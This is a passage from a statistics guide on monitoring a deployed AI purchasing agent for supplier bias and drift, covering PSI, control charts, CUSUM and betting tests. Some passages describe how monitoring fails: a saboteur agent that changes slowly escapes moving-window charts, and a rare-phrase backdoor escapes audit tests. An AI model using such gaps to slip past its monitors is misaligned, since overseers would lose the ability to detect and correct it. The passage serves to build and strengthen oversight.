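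By the customary rule, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, one from 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher means action is needed. The thresholds vary slightly, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, puts the upper one at 0.2. Under the usual thresholds, the purchasing company would dismiss a statistically clear ten-point lean. A would have to receive 132 of the 200 orders before the PSI showed moderate change, and 148 before it showed a need for action.

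The formula also doesn't include sample size, so a 60–40 split has a PSI of 0.04 whether it comes from 20 proposals or 20,000. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objected that practitioners used the cut-offs without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes. According to *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023), fixed cut-offs lead banks to rebuild their models too often when samples are small and not often enough when samples are large.

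False alarms can be very frequent. If a team sorts 100 old and 100 new proposals into ten categories and the underlying distribution has not changed, chance alone would push the PSI above 0.10 about 83% of the time and above 0.25 about 19% of the time.

### A threshold that depends on the sample

Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, extends Yurdakul's work and argues that the fixed bands should serve only as labels, never as decision rules. The alternative is to multiply the PSI by a factor that accounts for the sample sizes. With n proposals in the baseline and m new ones, the calibrated statistic is

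nm/(n + m) × PSI

When nothing has changed and the samples are reasonably large, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables. The number of variables in the sum, known as the degrees of freedom, is one less than the number of categories. At the 5% level, the alarm threshold is 3.84 for two categories, 9.49 for five and 16.92 for ten.

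If the baseline is a fixed target instead of a sample, the factor is m. The purchasing company's target is fixed at 50%, so its statistic is 200 × 0.0405, or 8.1, well above 3.84. The square root of 8.1 is 2.85, almost the same as the 2.83 standard errors from the simple test, because the two tests are essentially the same when there are two categories and a fixed target. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) uses a calibrated PSI for a similar purpose, to check that a system has assigned users evenly to the groups in an experiment.

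The result is weaker if the 50% comes from an earlier sample. Suppose the company compares this week with a week in which A received 100 of 200 orders. The factor is then 200 × 200/400, or 100, and the statistic is 4.05. The p-value rises from about 0.005 to 0.044, because the earlier even split could have been partly due to chance.

Teams that use the fixed-target factor when both distributions are estimated from samples will get many false alarms. In Ba's simulations with five categories and equal sample sizes, this mistake raised the false alarm rate from 5% to about 32%. With two categories, the rate would be about 17%.

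Adding categories makes a lean toward one of them harder to detect. A statistic of 8.1 is significant with two suppliers but wouldn't be with five. If the company already suspects that the agent favours A, it should compare A with all the other suppliers combined. It should also combine small categories. The chi-squared approximation becomes unreliable when a category's expected count is below about five, and the PSI is undefined if a supplier gets no proposals. For data with many small categories, Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that is defined even when a category is empty.

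#### Which category changed

Ba gives an invented example of a bank's chatbot that sorts customers' messages by topic. Each of two weeks has 5,000 messages:

| Topic | Last week | This week | Share of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 25% | 33% | 61% |
| Block card | 22% | 22% | 0% |
| Transfer | 20% | 18% | 6% |
| Billing | 18% | 15% | 15% |
| Other | 15% | 12% | 19% |

The PSI is 0.036, which counts as little change under the fixed bands, but the calibrated statistic is about 90, well above the threshold of 9.49. Chance alone would almost never produce such a difference.

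The last column shows each category's contribution to the G-statistic, a likelihood-ratio measure that gives nearly the same result as the calibrated PSI when the change is small. By default, Ba's method flags any category that contributes more than twice an equal share. With five categories that threshold is 40%, so the method flags only questions about balances. With two suppliers the threshold is 100%, so the method can never flag either one. This matters little, because any increase in A's share is matched by an equal decrease in B's.

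Ba says the sign of a category's contribution shows whether the category grew or shrank, but this is true only with a fixed baseline. When both distributions come from samples, every contribution is positive or zero. Billing, for example, shrank from 18% to 15% but still has a positive contribution, so an analyst has to check the original percentages to see which way a category moved.

Ba presents the example as one where the fixed bands are misleading. But the change is small on Ba's own scale, which is close to "little change". The bands may be a tolerable guide to the size of a change. Their main failing is that they don't distinguish a real change from chance. The company would need to judge the size in its own terms anyway, because ten points of its orders could be worth a lot of money to supplier B.

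### How many proposals the company needs

A test can easily miss a lean that exists. Its power is the probability that it will detect a lean of a given size, and 80% is a common target. For a fixed baseline of 50% and a true share of s, the number of proposals needed is approximately

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(s(1 − s))]² / (s − 0.5)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

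| True share of A | Proposals needed | At 200 a week | At 10 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | a day or two | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 194 | 1 week | 19 weeks |
| 55% | 783 | 4 weeks | 18 months |
| 53% | about 2,180 | 11 weeks | 4 years |
| 51% | about 19,600 | nearly 2 years | 38 years |

Detecting the ten-point lean takes 194 proposals here, fewer than the average of 229 needed to reach odds of 100 to 1 earlier, because the 5% level is an easier standard. These numbers agree fairly well with a case study by Nigenda and colleagues, who used a public dataset in which two groups' outcomes differed by about 20 percentage points and set their monitor to tolerate a difference of up to 11. The monitor raised an alarm slightly less than 80% of the time with about 200 records and was almost always right with about 2,000.

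Ba offers a more general planning rule, but the purchasing company would need about 760 proposals to detect the ten-point lean with it. The rule requires the estimated divergence to be clearly above zero relative to its own standard error. For a small lean, the divergence grows with the square of the lean, so its relative error is about twice the lean's and the required sample is about four times as large. The plain formula is better for a question as simple as A's share.

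Ba's rule does draw attention to the size of the baseline sample. If the company compares the agent's proposals with 150 old orders, it can't reach 80% power to detect a ten-point difference, however many new proposals it collects, because the old share remains too uncertain. With two samples of equal size, it would need about 390 in each.

#### Agents that make few proposals

Most tests of a rarely used agent will find no significant skew, which is only weak evidence that the agent is unbiased. Suppose a company uses an agent for 20 large contracts a year. The test would be significant only if one supplier received at least 15 of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias after a year, the agent's true rate of choosing that supplier would have to be about 80%.

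The company should work this out before it collects the data. Miller (2024) makes the same suggestion for tests of language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. A team with a fixed number of questions can calculate the smallest difference it could detect, then decide whether the test is worth running. If the company's test isn't worth running as planned, it could pool data from several years or several similar agents, though pooling can hide a bias that only one of them has. It could also run the agent on extra test orders or rely more on case review.

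A confidence interval makes an insignificant result easier to interpret. If A gets 110 of 200 orders, the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 62%, so the company can rule out a 70% lean but not a 60% one. The true fault rate can also be above zero when a batch contains no faults. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that no harmful answers in 520 independent trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.57%. For 200 trials the limit is about 1.5%.

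### Testing many slices

The purchasing company may want to check for skew by several attributes, such as region, order size and product type. If it runs 40 tests at the 5% level and the agent's proposals aren't skewed in any of the ways tested, it will still get two false positives on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

Under the Bonferroni correction, which Duzan and Cooper Stickland applied to their ratings, each of the 40 slices would need a p-value of at most 0.05/40, or 0.00125. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%. A slice of 200 orders would now need at least 123 for A to qualify, since 120 gives a p-value of about 0.005.

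The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. The company sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 1/40 of 0.05, the second with 2/40 of 0.05, and so on. It finds the last p-value that is at or below its limit, then accepts that finding and all those with smaller p-values. Suppose the five smallest are:

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
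|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.00250 | 0.00125 |
| 3 | 0.0031 | 0.00375 | 0.00125 |
| 4 | 0.0046 | 0.00500 | 0.00125 |
| 5 | 0.0200 | 0.00625 | 0.00125 |

If none of the other 35 is below its limit, Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four findings and Bonferroni accepts one. Benjamini–Hochberg has a weaker guarantee, which is that on average no more than 5% of findings will be false. This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence. The tradeoff seems worthwhile if the company only wants a list of slices to investigate. Bonferroni is safer if the company would drop a supplier or accuse a vendor based on one slice.

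Benjamini–Hochberg and Bonferroni give similar answers when the differences are large. Ba describes 50 tests in which six findings are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg. The paper reports one under Bonferroni, but five of the listed p-values are below the Bonferroni limit of 0.001.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can change conclusions even with a lot of data. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the scores of nine language models on a test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, and each would probably have been significant without correction. The analysis used Holm's method, a refinement of Bonferroni that relaxes the limit slightly after each significant result. Chandrahas corrected for all 36 comparisons because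 leaving out unreported ones is a common error. For the purchasing company, this means counting every slice that someone looked at, including those nobody reported.

Slicing also leaves fewer orders for each test. If one week's 200 orders are divided equally among 40 slices, each slice has five. Even if all five go to A, the p-value is 0.0625, so no slice could be significant even without a correction. To have 80% power to detect a ten-point lean, each slice would need about 410 orders with a Bonferroni correction, compared with 194 without one. Forty slices would then need 16,400 orders, or about 82 weeks' worth. The company would do better to choose three or four slices in advance and use the others only to suggest what to test on new data. Repeating a test every week also increases the chance of a false alarm, so weekly testing requires methods designed for monitoring over time.

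### Proposals from the same session

The calculations so far assume that proposals are independent, but proposals from the same session often resemble each other. Suppose the 200 proposals come from 20 sessions, ten from each.

The within-session correlation, usually written ρ, measures the resemblance. It is 0 if two proposals from the same session are no more alike than two from different sessions, and 1 if all the proposals in a session are the same. With k proposals per session, the variance of A's share grows by a factor called the design effect:

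design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

With k = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 200 proposals carry about as much information as 200/1.9, or 105, independent ones. The deviation shrinks from 2.83 standard errors to 2.83/√1.9, or about 2.05, and the p-value rises from 0.005 to about 0.04.

Even that is slightly optimistic, because 20 sessions are too few to estimate the variation between sessions very reliably. Anglin recommends an additional correction based on the number of groups. In a simulation with 20 people, about 30 texts each and a correlation of about 0.1, adjusting only for the design effect produced 95% intervals that contained the true value 93.0% of the time. The additional correction raised this to 94.7%. For the purchasing company, the correction is to use a t-distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, which requires 2.09 standard errors for significance at the 5%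 level, so the result of 2.05 now falls just short.

So a correlation of only 0.1 can turn a clear finding into a doubtful one. It also raises the number of proposals needed to detect a ten-point lean from 194 to about 370.

#### Measuring the correlation

The correlation varies so much between datasets that it's risky to assume a value:

- *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation within a rule was about 0.9, giving a design effect of about 40 and widening a typical margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.
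- Miller compared naive standard errors with ones that allowed for groups of related questions. The correct ones were 3.05 times as large on one reading-comprehension test and 1.10 times as large on another.
- *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found practically no effect in people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, where very few votes shared a prompt.

The purchasing company can estimate the correlation from its log by calculating A's share of the proposals in each session. If the ten proposals in a session were independent, these shares would have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. A standard deviation of about 22 points would imply a correlation of 0.1. Twenty sessions would give only a rough estimate, so it makes sense to include sessions from earlier weeks.

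Alternatively, the company can treat each session as one observation and run a t-test on the 20 shares, which accounts for the correlation automatically. For more complicated measures, it can use a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole sessions at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. Anglin found that the cluster bootstrap could still give intervals that were too narrow when there were few groups with many texts each.

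Longer sessions are a poor substitute for more sessions. If proposals within a session have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the session can never provide more information than ten independent proposals, because the limit is 1/ρ. The limit is much lower for an LLM judge that rates the same item repeatedly. On one dataset in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same judge carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Treating those ten ratings as independent would make a label look much more certain than it is.

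The company also needs to calculate the design effect separately for each feature. In an experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows gave as much information as about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile. Likewise, supplier choices might be very similar within a session while unsupported claims are scattered almost at random.

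All the counts should use the same unit. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported a harmful result for 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, so they had scored 1,640 responses, and readers can't tell from the published numbers what share of those responses was harmful. The number of sessions that contained an unsupported claim is a different finding from the number of proposals that contained one, and the company should decide which it wants before it counts.

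### Scores and embeddings

Some features are numbers instead of categories, such as a judge's score for how strongly an explanation favours A. A t-test compares the average scores in two batches, so it would miss a change that left the average the same, such as moderate scores being replaced by a mix of very high and very low ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect such a change because it compares the share of scores at or below each value in the two batches and finds the largest difference. Nigenda and colleagues use variants of both tests. For categories, they use the largest difference in any one category's share. In the purchasing example this is ten points, which is much easier to explain to a manager than a PSI of 0.04.

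Maximum mean discrepancy compares how similar the texts are within each batch with how similar they are across the two batches. This avoids the serious multiple-comparisons problem that testing each number in an embedding separately would create. A permutation test then shuffles the texts between the batches many times to measure how large a difference arises by chance. If the texts are grouped into sessions, the company should shuffle whole sessions rather than individual texts.

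Another method is to train a classifier to distinguish this month's explanations from the baseline ones. If it does better than chance on sessions left out of training, the two batches differ. But the difference may be only a new delivery address or a longer greeting, so someone still has to read the explanations that the classifier separates most clearly.

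## Watching for drift over time

A test that works well once can produce many false alarms when repeated every week, just as it can when applied to many slices. Suppose the purchasing company tests each week's 200 orders at the 5% level, and the agent stays unbiased all year. The chance of at least one false alarm during the year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%, and on average the company will have two or three.

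Testing the running total for the year reduces the problem, because consecutive totals share most of their orders. But if the company tests that total every week at the 5% level, it still has roughly a one in three chance of a false alarm by December, and the chance keeps rising as long as the testing continues.

A monitor that runs continuously should be judged differently from a one-off test, by its false alarm rate and its detection delay. The false alarm rate is how often it raises an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of proposals, or the amount of time, between a change and the alarm. For any given method, a stricter threshold lowers the false alarm rate but lengthens the delay.

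Earlier proposals can also influence later ones. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that the outputs of a deployed model form a dependent sequence, because users react to earlier answers and their reactions can feed into later ones. Xie suggests that statisticians ask "Has the system's behavior changed?" as well as whether one answer is good. The purchasing agent's proposals also form a dependent sequence if it reads old orders before making a new proposal.

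### False alarms from common drift detectors

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms by monitoring data that never changed. Each simulated month had 30 daily batches, all drawn at random from the same table of income records. The detectors included the PSI with a fixed threshold of 0.2, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, maximum mean discrepancy and a classifier trained to tell new data from old. Every alarm was false, and these are the average numbers of days with one:

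| Records per day | PSI | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Maximum mean discrepancy | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

With 100 records or fewer, the PSI would have raised a false alarm almost every day. The other methods raised far fewer, but a useful detector must also catch real shifts. When Singh added real shifts to the data, maximum mean discrepancy hardly ever detected them at its default settings, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the affected days.

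Some of the results are puzzling. A single daily test at the 5% level should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test must have been stricter in practice than its nominal level. Singh also says a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables list the same counts with and without it.

#### A threshold from the wrong comparison

A company can also get false alarms if it calculates its threshold from samples of the wrong size. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) simulates a monitor for AI agents at financial institutions. The monitor represents an agent's written reasoning as embeddings, averages those from the latest 100 runs, and measures how far that average is from the average for a set of approved runs. The highest-risk agents have 500 approved runs each. One way to estimate how much distance arises by chance is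 to split these runs into halves of 250 and compare the two averages. A threshold set this way flagged about 90% of the unchanged agents in the highest-risk tier, although the intended rate was 5%.

The variance of the difference between two averages is proportional to 1/n + 1/m, where n and m are the sample sizes. For two halves of 250 runs each, that is 0.008. For 500 approved runs and 100 recent ones, it is 0.012, so the real comparison has 50% more variance than the one used to set the threshold. The embeddings in the simulation had 128 dimensions, enough for the chance differences to largely average out. The total distance is therefore similar every time, and a 50% increase in variance puts almost every unchanged agent over the threshold. For a single number such as A's share, the same mismatch would raise the false alarm rate only from 5% to about 11%.

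Narayanan and Nagaraj fixed this by repeatedly drawing samples of the right sizes, 500 and 100, from the approved runs. The monitor then passed all ten unchanged agents and flagged all seven whose reasoning they had altered. But the agents were artificial vectors and the alterations were large, at least 3.3 times the threshold, so the simulation doesn't show how well the monitor would detect a subtle change.

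### The control chart

A control chart, the tool that Shewhart sketched in 1924, avoids most false alarms by using a much stricter limit than the 5% level. The company plots A's share each week and draws a line three standard errors above and below the share it expects. For an expected share p and n orders, University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the limits as

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 200, the limits are 39.4% and 60.6%. An unbiased agent would go outside them about once in 440 weeks, so the chance of a false alarm in a year falls from 93% to about 11%.

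The wider limit delays detection. A week in which A gets 120 of the 200 orders raises no alarm, because 60% is just inside the limit, although the same count was clearly significant in a one-off test. A must get at least 122 orders to trigger an alarm. An agent with a true rate of 60% reaches that number in about 41% of weeks, so the company would wait two or three weeks on average. With a true rate of 55%, the chance is only about 5% a week and the average wait is about 20 weeks.

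The company could instead plot four weeks at a time. The limits would then be about 5.3 points from the centre, and the average time to detect a 55% lean would fall to a little over nine weeks. However, if a faulty update suddenly sent nearly every order to A, the chart would not show it until the four weeks ended.

The University of Minnesota Morris guide distinguishes between limits set from a specified standard and limits set from the data. Limits set from the data, like any baseline taken from the agent's past, can hide a lean that began at launch. Suppose A gets 60% of orders in the first few months and the company uses that as the centre line. The limits are then 49.6% and 70.4%, so the lean will almost never cause an alarm. If someone corrected the agent and A's share dropped to 50%, the chart would raise an alarm in nearly half of the following weeks.

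The limits also depend on how many orders arrive. In a holiday week with only 50, they would be about 29% and 71%.

### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

The chart treats each week separately, so it misses evidence that accumulates across weeks. Suppose A gets 116, 118, 114 and 120 of the 200 orders in four consecutive weeks. No week exceeds the limit, but the total of 468 out of 800 is 4.8 standard errors above the expected 400, which would almost never happen by chance.

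CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, carries the evidence forward. It dates from a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. To look for a 55% lean toward A, the company would do the following:

1. Start a running sum at zero.
2. After each proposal, add its log likelihood ratio. This is ln(0.55/0.5), or +0.095, when the agent proposes A, and ln(0.45/0.5), or −0.105, when it proposes B.
3. If the sum is below zero, reset it to zero.
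4. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, h.

For example, if the first five proposals are B, A, A, B and A, the sum goes 0, 0.095, 0.191, 0.085, 0.181. The first B leaves it at zero because of the reset.

Over a week of 200 orders, an agent with a 55% lean adds about 1 to the sum on average. Without the reset, an unbiased agent would subtract about 1 a week on average, leaving the sum near −52 after a year. If the agent then developed a 55% lean, the sum would take about another year to return to zero. The reset prevents this delay, so earlier unbiased proposals can't hide a new lean.

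The reset also means that nobody has to guess when the lean began, because the sum equals the highest total log likelihood ratio over all possible starting points. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains this property and uses CUSUM to find the step at which a model's reasoning turns from uncertain to confident. After an alarm, the last time the sum was at zero is a rough estimate of when the change happened. The company can compare that estimate with the dates of its model and prompt updates.

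#### Choosing the threshold

The threshold h determines both the false alarm rate and the detection delay. The table compares the chart's upper limit with two CUSUM thresholds, using standard approximations for CUSUM and assuming that proposals are independent. The first row gives the average time between false alarms, and the other rows give the average detection delay.

| True share of A | Upper chart limit | CUSUM, h = 6.7 | CUSUM, h = 12 |
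|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lean) | 880 weeks | 900 weeks | 180,000 weeks |
| 53% | 71 weeks | 15 weeks | 38 weeks |
| 55% | 20 weeks | 6 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 60% | 2.4 weeks | 2.2 weeks | 4 weeks |

A CUSUM with h = 6.7 has nearly the same false alarm rate as the upper chart limit but detects a 55% lean in less than a third of the time. For a 60% lean, it has almost no advantage. Similarly, SAS's software manual *XCHART Statement* describes CUSUM as more efficient for shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. In the purchasing example, a 55% share is 1.4 weekly standard errors from the target and a 60% share is 2.8.

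These figures cover only a lean toward supplier A. To also detect a lean toward B, the company would run a second sum with the suppliers swapped, which doubles the number of false alarms.

Someone could arrive at the threshold of 12 from a mathematical guarantee. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) prove that, for a general class of monitors that includes CUSUM, an alarm threshold of 1/α before taking logarithms gives an average wait of at least 1/α observations for a false alarm. A threshold of h = 12 corresponds to e¹², or about 163,000 proposals, which is 814 weeks. That is only a minimum, and the chart's actual average is around 180,000 weeks. The threshold is therefore more cautious than necessary, and the company waits 11 weeks instead of 6 to detect a 55% lean.

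The guarantee is more useful when nobody can calculate the actual rate. For example, Shin and colleagues monitored a basketball team's winning margins, for which they had no good statistical model. In the purchasing example, the company knows what an unbiased agent's choices should look like, so it would do better to simulate those choices and use the results to choose h.

The simulation should reproduce how proposals arrive in sessions. With ten proposals per session and a within-session correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier example, the CUSUM with h = 6.7 would average roughly 70 weeks between false alarms instead of about 900. The average time between false alarms at the chart's upper limit would shrink by almost as much.

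The lean chosen for the calculation also acts as a tolerance. A sum designed for a 55% lean rises on average only if A's true share is above about 52.5%, so a 52% lean would take a very long time to cause an alarm. A company that wanted to detect a two-point lean sooner would have to design the sum for a lean of less than five points and accept a longer delay in detecting larger leans.

### Tests that allow any number of looks

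Statisticians explain another way to deal with repeated looks as a betting game. An observer starts with $1 and, before each proposal, bets a tenth of her money at even odds that the agent will propose A. Each A multiplies her money by 1.1 and each B by 0.9, the same likelihood ratios as in the CUSUM above.

If the agent is unbiased, the game is fair and her expected wealth stays at $1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that she *ever* reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check her wealth after every order and declare a bias as soon as she has $20, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm however long it continues. If the agent has a 55% lean, she reaches $20 after about 600 proposals on average, or three weeks.

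Because this test lets the company look at the results at any time, it needs more proposals. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 55% lean, the company would need about 880 proposals with this test, but about 620 with a test for a lean toward A that it carried out once, at a time fixed in advance. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) makes the same criticism of betting tests in general, which often lose substantial power when there is a fixed maximum sample size. Betting tests make more sense for a company that doesn't know how many orders it will have or can't stop its managers from looking.

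The observer may also change her bet as she learns, as long as she sets each stake before she knows the result. She could begin by betting on either supplier, notice that A is doing well, and move her money to A. This helps when nobody knows what kind of change to expect.

#### Betting on a model's behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2024) applied this method to language models in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They gave the same prompts to an original model and a possibly altered one, and scored each response for a behaviour such as toxicity. They trained a small neural network on the scores from earlier batches and used it to bet that the differences it had found would appear in the next batch.

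The method was tested on three small open models fine-tuned to remove their safety training, with ten altered versions saved of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected the change in almost 80% of cases even for the altered Llama 3 versions closest to the original. When both sets of responses came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. The models are old now, but the guarantee on false alarms doesn't depend on the model being tested.

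Richter and colleagues also added a tolerance, which reduces the winnings from each bet so that a small difference no longer makes money. They suggest basing it on variation that the user already accepts. In one experiment, they set it to the change in translation quality from adding worked examples to the prompt. A model that was much better at translation still exceeded this tolerance in nearly all runs after 100 prompts.

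The method requires the original model for comparison, and the purchasing company may lose access to that model once the provider retires it. The method is also poor at finding isolated changes, such as a backdoor that alters the model's behaviour only after a rare phrase. If the agent favoured A only for orders of laboratory glassware, ordinary prompts would probably not reveal the bias.

#### From testing to detecting a change

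The simple betting test has the same problem as a CUSUM without a reset. If the agent is unbiased for a year, the observer loses nearly all her money, and a lean that begins afterwards would take more than a year to bring her to $20. She can avoid this by starting a new $1 bet at every proposal. Shin and colleagues show that CUSUM corresponds to the largest amount that any of these bets has produced, while the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds them all together. Because new bets keep starting, one will eventually make enough money by luck to raise a false alarm. The company therefore can't keep the chance of ever having a false alarm below 5%, but it gets a minimum average time between false alarms instead. According to the survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), these were the first monitors with a proven minimum for many problems where the data follow no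 known formula.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) extended this to a single stream of text or images, with no second model running alongside it. At each step, the method estimates when a change might have occurred and trains a classifier to distinguish items before that point from items after it. It then bets that the next item will resemble the later ones. To make the bet fair, it compares the item's score with the average score of a separate calibration set collected before monitoring began.

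In one version, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions for the classifier to use. The researchers tried it on a stream of restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The model proposed questions such as whether a review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere, and this version detected the change faster than the others. It also beat a monitor that used example sentences and embeddings to look for ambiance from the start, so knowing what to look for may not help much if the measurement is poor.

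They also used real clinical notes drafted by an AI system at the University of California, San Francisco, and the doctors' edits to them. The drafts came from the 60 days before and after a known model update in the rheumatology department. The monitors that learned what to look for raised an alarm substantially sooner than those with a fixed measure. This time, embeddings worked better than the proposed questions, probably because the update had changed the structure of the whole note. But the hospital's AI team found the questions more useful because they suggested what had changed. Doctors were now making fewer edits to restructure the notes or remove unnecessary content.

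In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues controlled false alarms with only 30 calibration items. That is too few for the purchasing company to estimate A's normal share, because the standard error would be about nine percentage points. If chance put the estimate at 45%, an unbiased agent would appear to have a five-point lean for as long as the monitor ran. A written target of 50% avoids this problem.

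A betting test can also reduce human labelling, which is useful for features harder to count than a supplier's name. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes a method that starts with a predicted label for every prompt and collects true labels for only some of them. Each true label corrects for prediction error, and it gets more weight if its prompt was unlikely to be selected. The labels collected so far can guide the choice of the next prompt, and labelling can stop as soon as the evidence reaches the threshold.

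### Fixed and moving references

All these methods compare new proposals with a reference, and the company has to decide whether that reference should change over time. Suppose supplier B closes its nearest warehouse, so that A should now get 60% of the orders. A chart with a fixed centre of 50% would keep raising alarms about an agent that had adapted correctly. If the company instead used the average of the last ten weeks as the centre, the alarms would stop once that average reflected the new pattern.

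But the moving average would also adapt to a bias. Suppose A's share rises by half a point a week for 20 weeks, from 50% to 60%, for no good reason. The average of the previous ten weeks would be less than three points behind, well within the limits, and the chart would raise an alarm in only about one week in 80. Ten weeks after the rise ended, the average would also be 60%, leaving no difference to detect. A CUSUM with a fixed reference of 50% would typically raise an alarm after about 12 weeks, when A's share was around 56%.

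In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) found this dilemma in a simulation of agents that learned by asking one another questions and storing the replies. Some of the correct answers changed over time, as the answer to a question about the weather would, so the agents had to keep learning to stay accurate. The researchers summarised the whole group's state as a single number and put it on a control chart. The chart raised repeated alarms about ordinary learning when its limits were fixed, but most of those alarms disappeared when the limits were based on a recent window.

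The researchers then had one agent start giving a set phrase instead of real answers. When it changed quickly, the chart with moving limits raised a clear alarm. When it changed gradually, the limits moved along with the group and the chart mostly raised no alarm. The gradual change also did more lasting harm, since the other agents' accuracy declined steadily and settled lower than after the sudden one.

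Helm and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a saboteur can exploit any chart with a moving window by changing slowly enough. They conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every adversary. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart doesn't solve the problem, because it also adapts to slow change if its reference moves, and it treats legitimate learning as drift if its reference is fixed. Helm and colleagues still suggest running a CUSUM alongside the moving-window chart, since a change slow enough to escape one may not escape the other.

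The purchasing agent needn't be malicious for this to matter, because the feedback loop through its order history could also change its behaviour slowly. The company should probably keep both references, because together they provide more information than either alone:

| Fixed reference | Moving reference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | A slow change, or an older one that has become normal |
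| No alarm | Alarm | A sudden change that stays close to the target |
| Alarm | Alarm | A large recent change |

For example, a jump in A's share from 44% to 56% would seldom cross the fixed limits but would probably cross the moving ones within a week or two. Whoever investigates should also check whether the cause is a mix shift or, for features that an LLM judge labels, a change in the judge.

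The fixed reference will sometimes need to change, for example if B closes its warehouse. A named person should make that decision and record the reason, so that the reference doesn't automatically follow the agent. Keeping the old reference on the chart would also help to show how far the agent has moved from the original 50% after several updates, each reasonable at the time.

### When drift is not an error

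A change in an agent's proposals may not mean that they have got worse. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu et al., 2022) provides some evidence for this from sales forecasts for three sets of retail data, monitored in March 2022. The forecasts and the data behind them drifted, with highly significant Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests throughout, but the forecasts remained about as accurate as before.

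The size of the datasets is part of the explanation. With 13.5 million forecasts in each sample, a difference of about 0.05 percentage points between the two distributions would have been significant at the 5% level. A tolerance would screen out differences that small. But in one dataset, the largest difference was 6.5 points, and the researchers still considered it unimportant in practice.

The study can't show that drift is useless as a warning, because accuracy never changed much in any of the three datasets. The longest evaluation lasted less than four weeks. The researchers acknowledge that the stable performance hampered their attempt to learn whether drift predicts a fall in accuracy.

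A change can also be an improvement. Many of the rheumatologists in the study by Zhou and colleagues said the model update had made the notes better structured and more precise about medication. The monitors correctly detected a change, but the hospital would have been wrong to reverse the update because of the alarm.

The objection is weaker when the company already suspects a lean toward one supplier. Drift in a sales forecast matters mainly as an early sign of lower accuracy, but in the purchasing example the company cares about the split between A and B itself, perhaps because it wants to avoid depending on one supplier. With two suppliers, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov difference of 6.5 points means that A's share has moved by 6.5 points, or 13 orders a week. If A's share rose, B loses those orders even if A delivers them all on time.

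This reply works only for features with an agreed target. The company has decided what A's share should be, but it probably has no view on how long the agent's explanations should be or how often they mention delivery. If those change, the objection applies in full. It makes sense to reserve alarms for the supplier shares and put the other features in a monthly report, where someone can review them without treating every change as a fault.

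## Testing the agent with paired inputs

Suppose the purchasing company has confirmed that its agent proposes A for 60% of the orders that either supplier could fill. A always comes first in the alphabetical catalogue, and it also has longer product descriptions and a better-known name. Any of these could be the cause, and because they occur together in every order, the company can learn almost nothing from past orders about which one matters.

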